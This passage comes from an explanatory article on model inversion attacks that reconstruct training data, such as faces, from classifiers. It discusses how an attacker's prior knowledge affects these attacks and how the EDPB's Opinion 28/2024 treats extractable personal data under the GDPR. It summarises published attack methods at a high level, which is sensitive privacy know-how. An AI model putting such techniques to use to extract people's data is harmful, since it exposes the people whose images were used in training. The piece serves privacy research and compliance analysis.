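The need for a prior reduces the privacy risk. Balle and colleagues show that when the attacker knows almost nothing about a record with many values, even very weak differential privacy makes successful reconstruction extremely unlikely. Their attack did worse than guessing the dataset mean when it lacked the model's starting weights. Jang and colleagues argue that published attacks often assume public data unrealistically close to the private data. For instance, several attacks on MNIST classifiers used a set of handwritten letters in which O, I, Z, A, S, t and g look like seven of the ten digits. The attacks often failed on digits that had no lookalike among the letters.

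But the prior knowledge that these attacks need is often easy to obtain. For step 1 of their attack, Balle and colleagues replaced CIFAR-10 images with images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, and the results hardly changed. Jang and colleagues used public images that resemble the private ones in small patches but not as whole images. Their discriminator scores these patches, 8 by 8 pixels in their illustration, so the generator has to produce realistic strokes but can arrange them freely. With Korean characters as the public data, the generator produced letters of the English alphabet. They report attack accuracy 5 percentage points higher than existing methods.

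The kind of prior matters as well. An attacker can easily get general knowledge, such as what an average face looks like, but it reveals almost nothing about Alice in particular. Specific knowledge, such as the mean of her own photographs, is hard to get, but an attacker who has it needs the model much less. A defence that depends on the attacker lacking general knowledge therefore relies on withholding information that is easy to find elsewhere.

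Such a defence also weakens over time. A model's owner can't recall copies of its parameters, while public datasets and generators keep improving. In 2015, attackers had no good generator of faces, and by 2022 they could download one. Secretly shifting the training data has the same weakness, because an attacker may be able to infer the shift from the weights. Balle and colleagues similarly assume that their attacker knows the training algorithm, because relying on secrecy is generally bad practice in security. It is safer to assume that the attacker has any prior obtainable with enough money or time, and to measure what the model adds to it. Attackers' lack of a good prior can still be a reason to expect fewer attacks in the near future.

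### Extractable data under European law

European data protection law takes a similar approach to the attacker's knowledge. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people but not to anonymous information. In 2024, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues opinions on how to apply the GDPR consistently, whether a model trained on personal data can count as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* says that it sometimes can, and that regulators should decide case by case.

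For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting a person's data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries must both be insignificant for everyone in the training data. Regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the owner or anyone else. This includes weighing the additional information an attacker may have, the cost and time of getting more, and future technology. A public dataset of faces or a free generator would clearly count among these means, so an owner can't assume that an attacker starts from random noise.

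This fits with measuring leakage relative to the prior. The regulator assumes the attacker has the prior, so comparing the attack's result with what the prior alone produces shows how much came from the model. The opinion doesn't require this comparison, but without it, a realistic face from a generator could be mistaken for personal data extracted from the classifier.

The opinion cites the 2015 face-recognition attack and *The Secret Revealer* among its evidence that extraction is possible. It also notes that extracted personal data may be inaccurate because they are statistical inferences. A blurred likeness of Alice could therefore be personal data, even if it matches none of her photographs. Models designed to provide personal data about people in the training set cannot be anonymous. A face recogniser that returns those people's names is probably such a model, whether or not anyone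 can invert it.

The EDPB lists differential privacy among the measures regulators should look for. But the test applies to each person, so a guarantee about average reconstruction error, like Bourne and Allison's, would not be enough on its own, and neither would a guarantee for single photographs.

The opinion also says that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. The October 2026 retests support this, since slightly changed versions of the standard attack recovered many more faces from models that had resisted the original. An owner who can't show that the measures worked may have breached the duty to demonstrate compliance. Anyone who uses a model that isn't anonymous needs a legal basis for processing the personal data in it. The GDPR doesn't apply to running an anonymous model, though it still applies to any new personal data that users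 enter.

The opinion rests on the GDPR's definition of personal data, which was under legislative debate in 2026. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend the GDPR and other digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position on the data protection part. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, which makes data harder to link to a person. The Council still had to negotiate the final text in trilogue talks. If its position on the definition prevails, the legal basis for the EDPB's test will stay the same.
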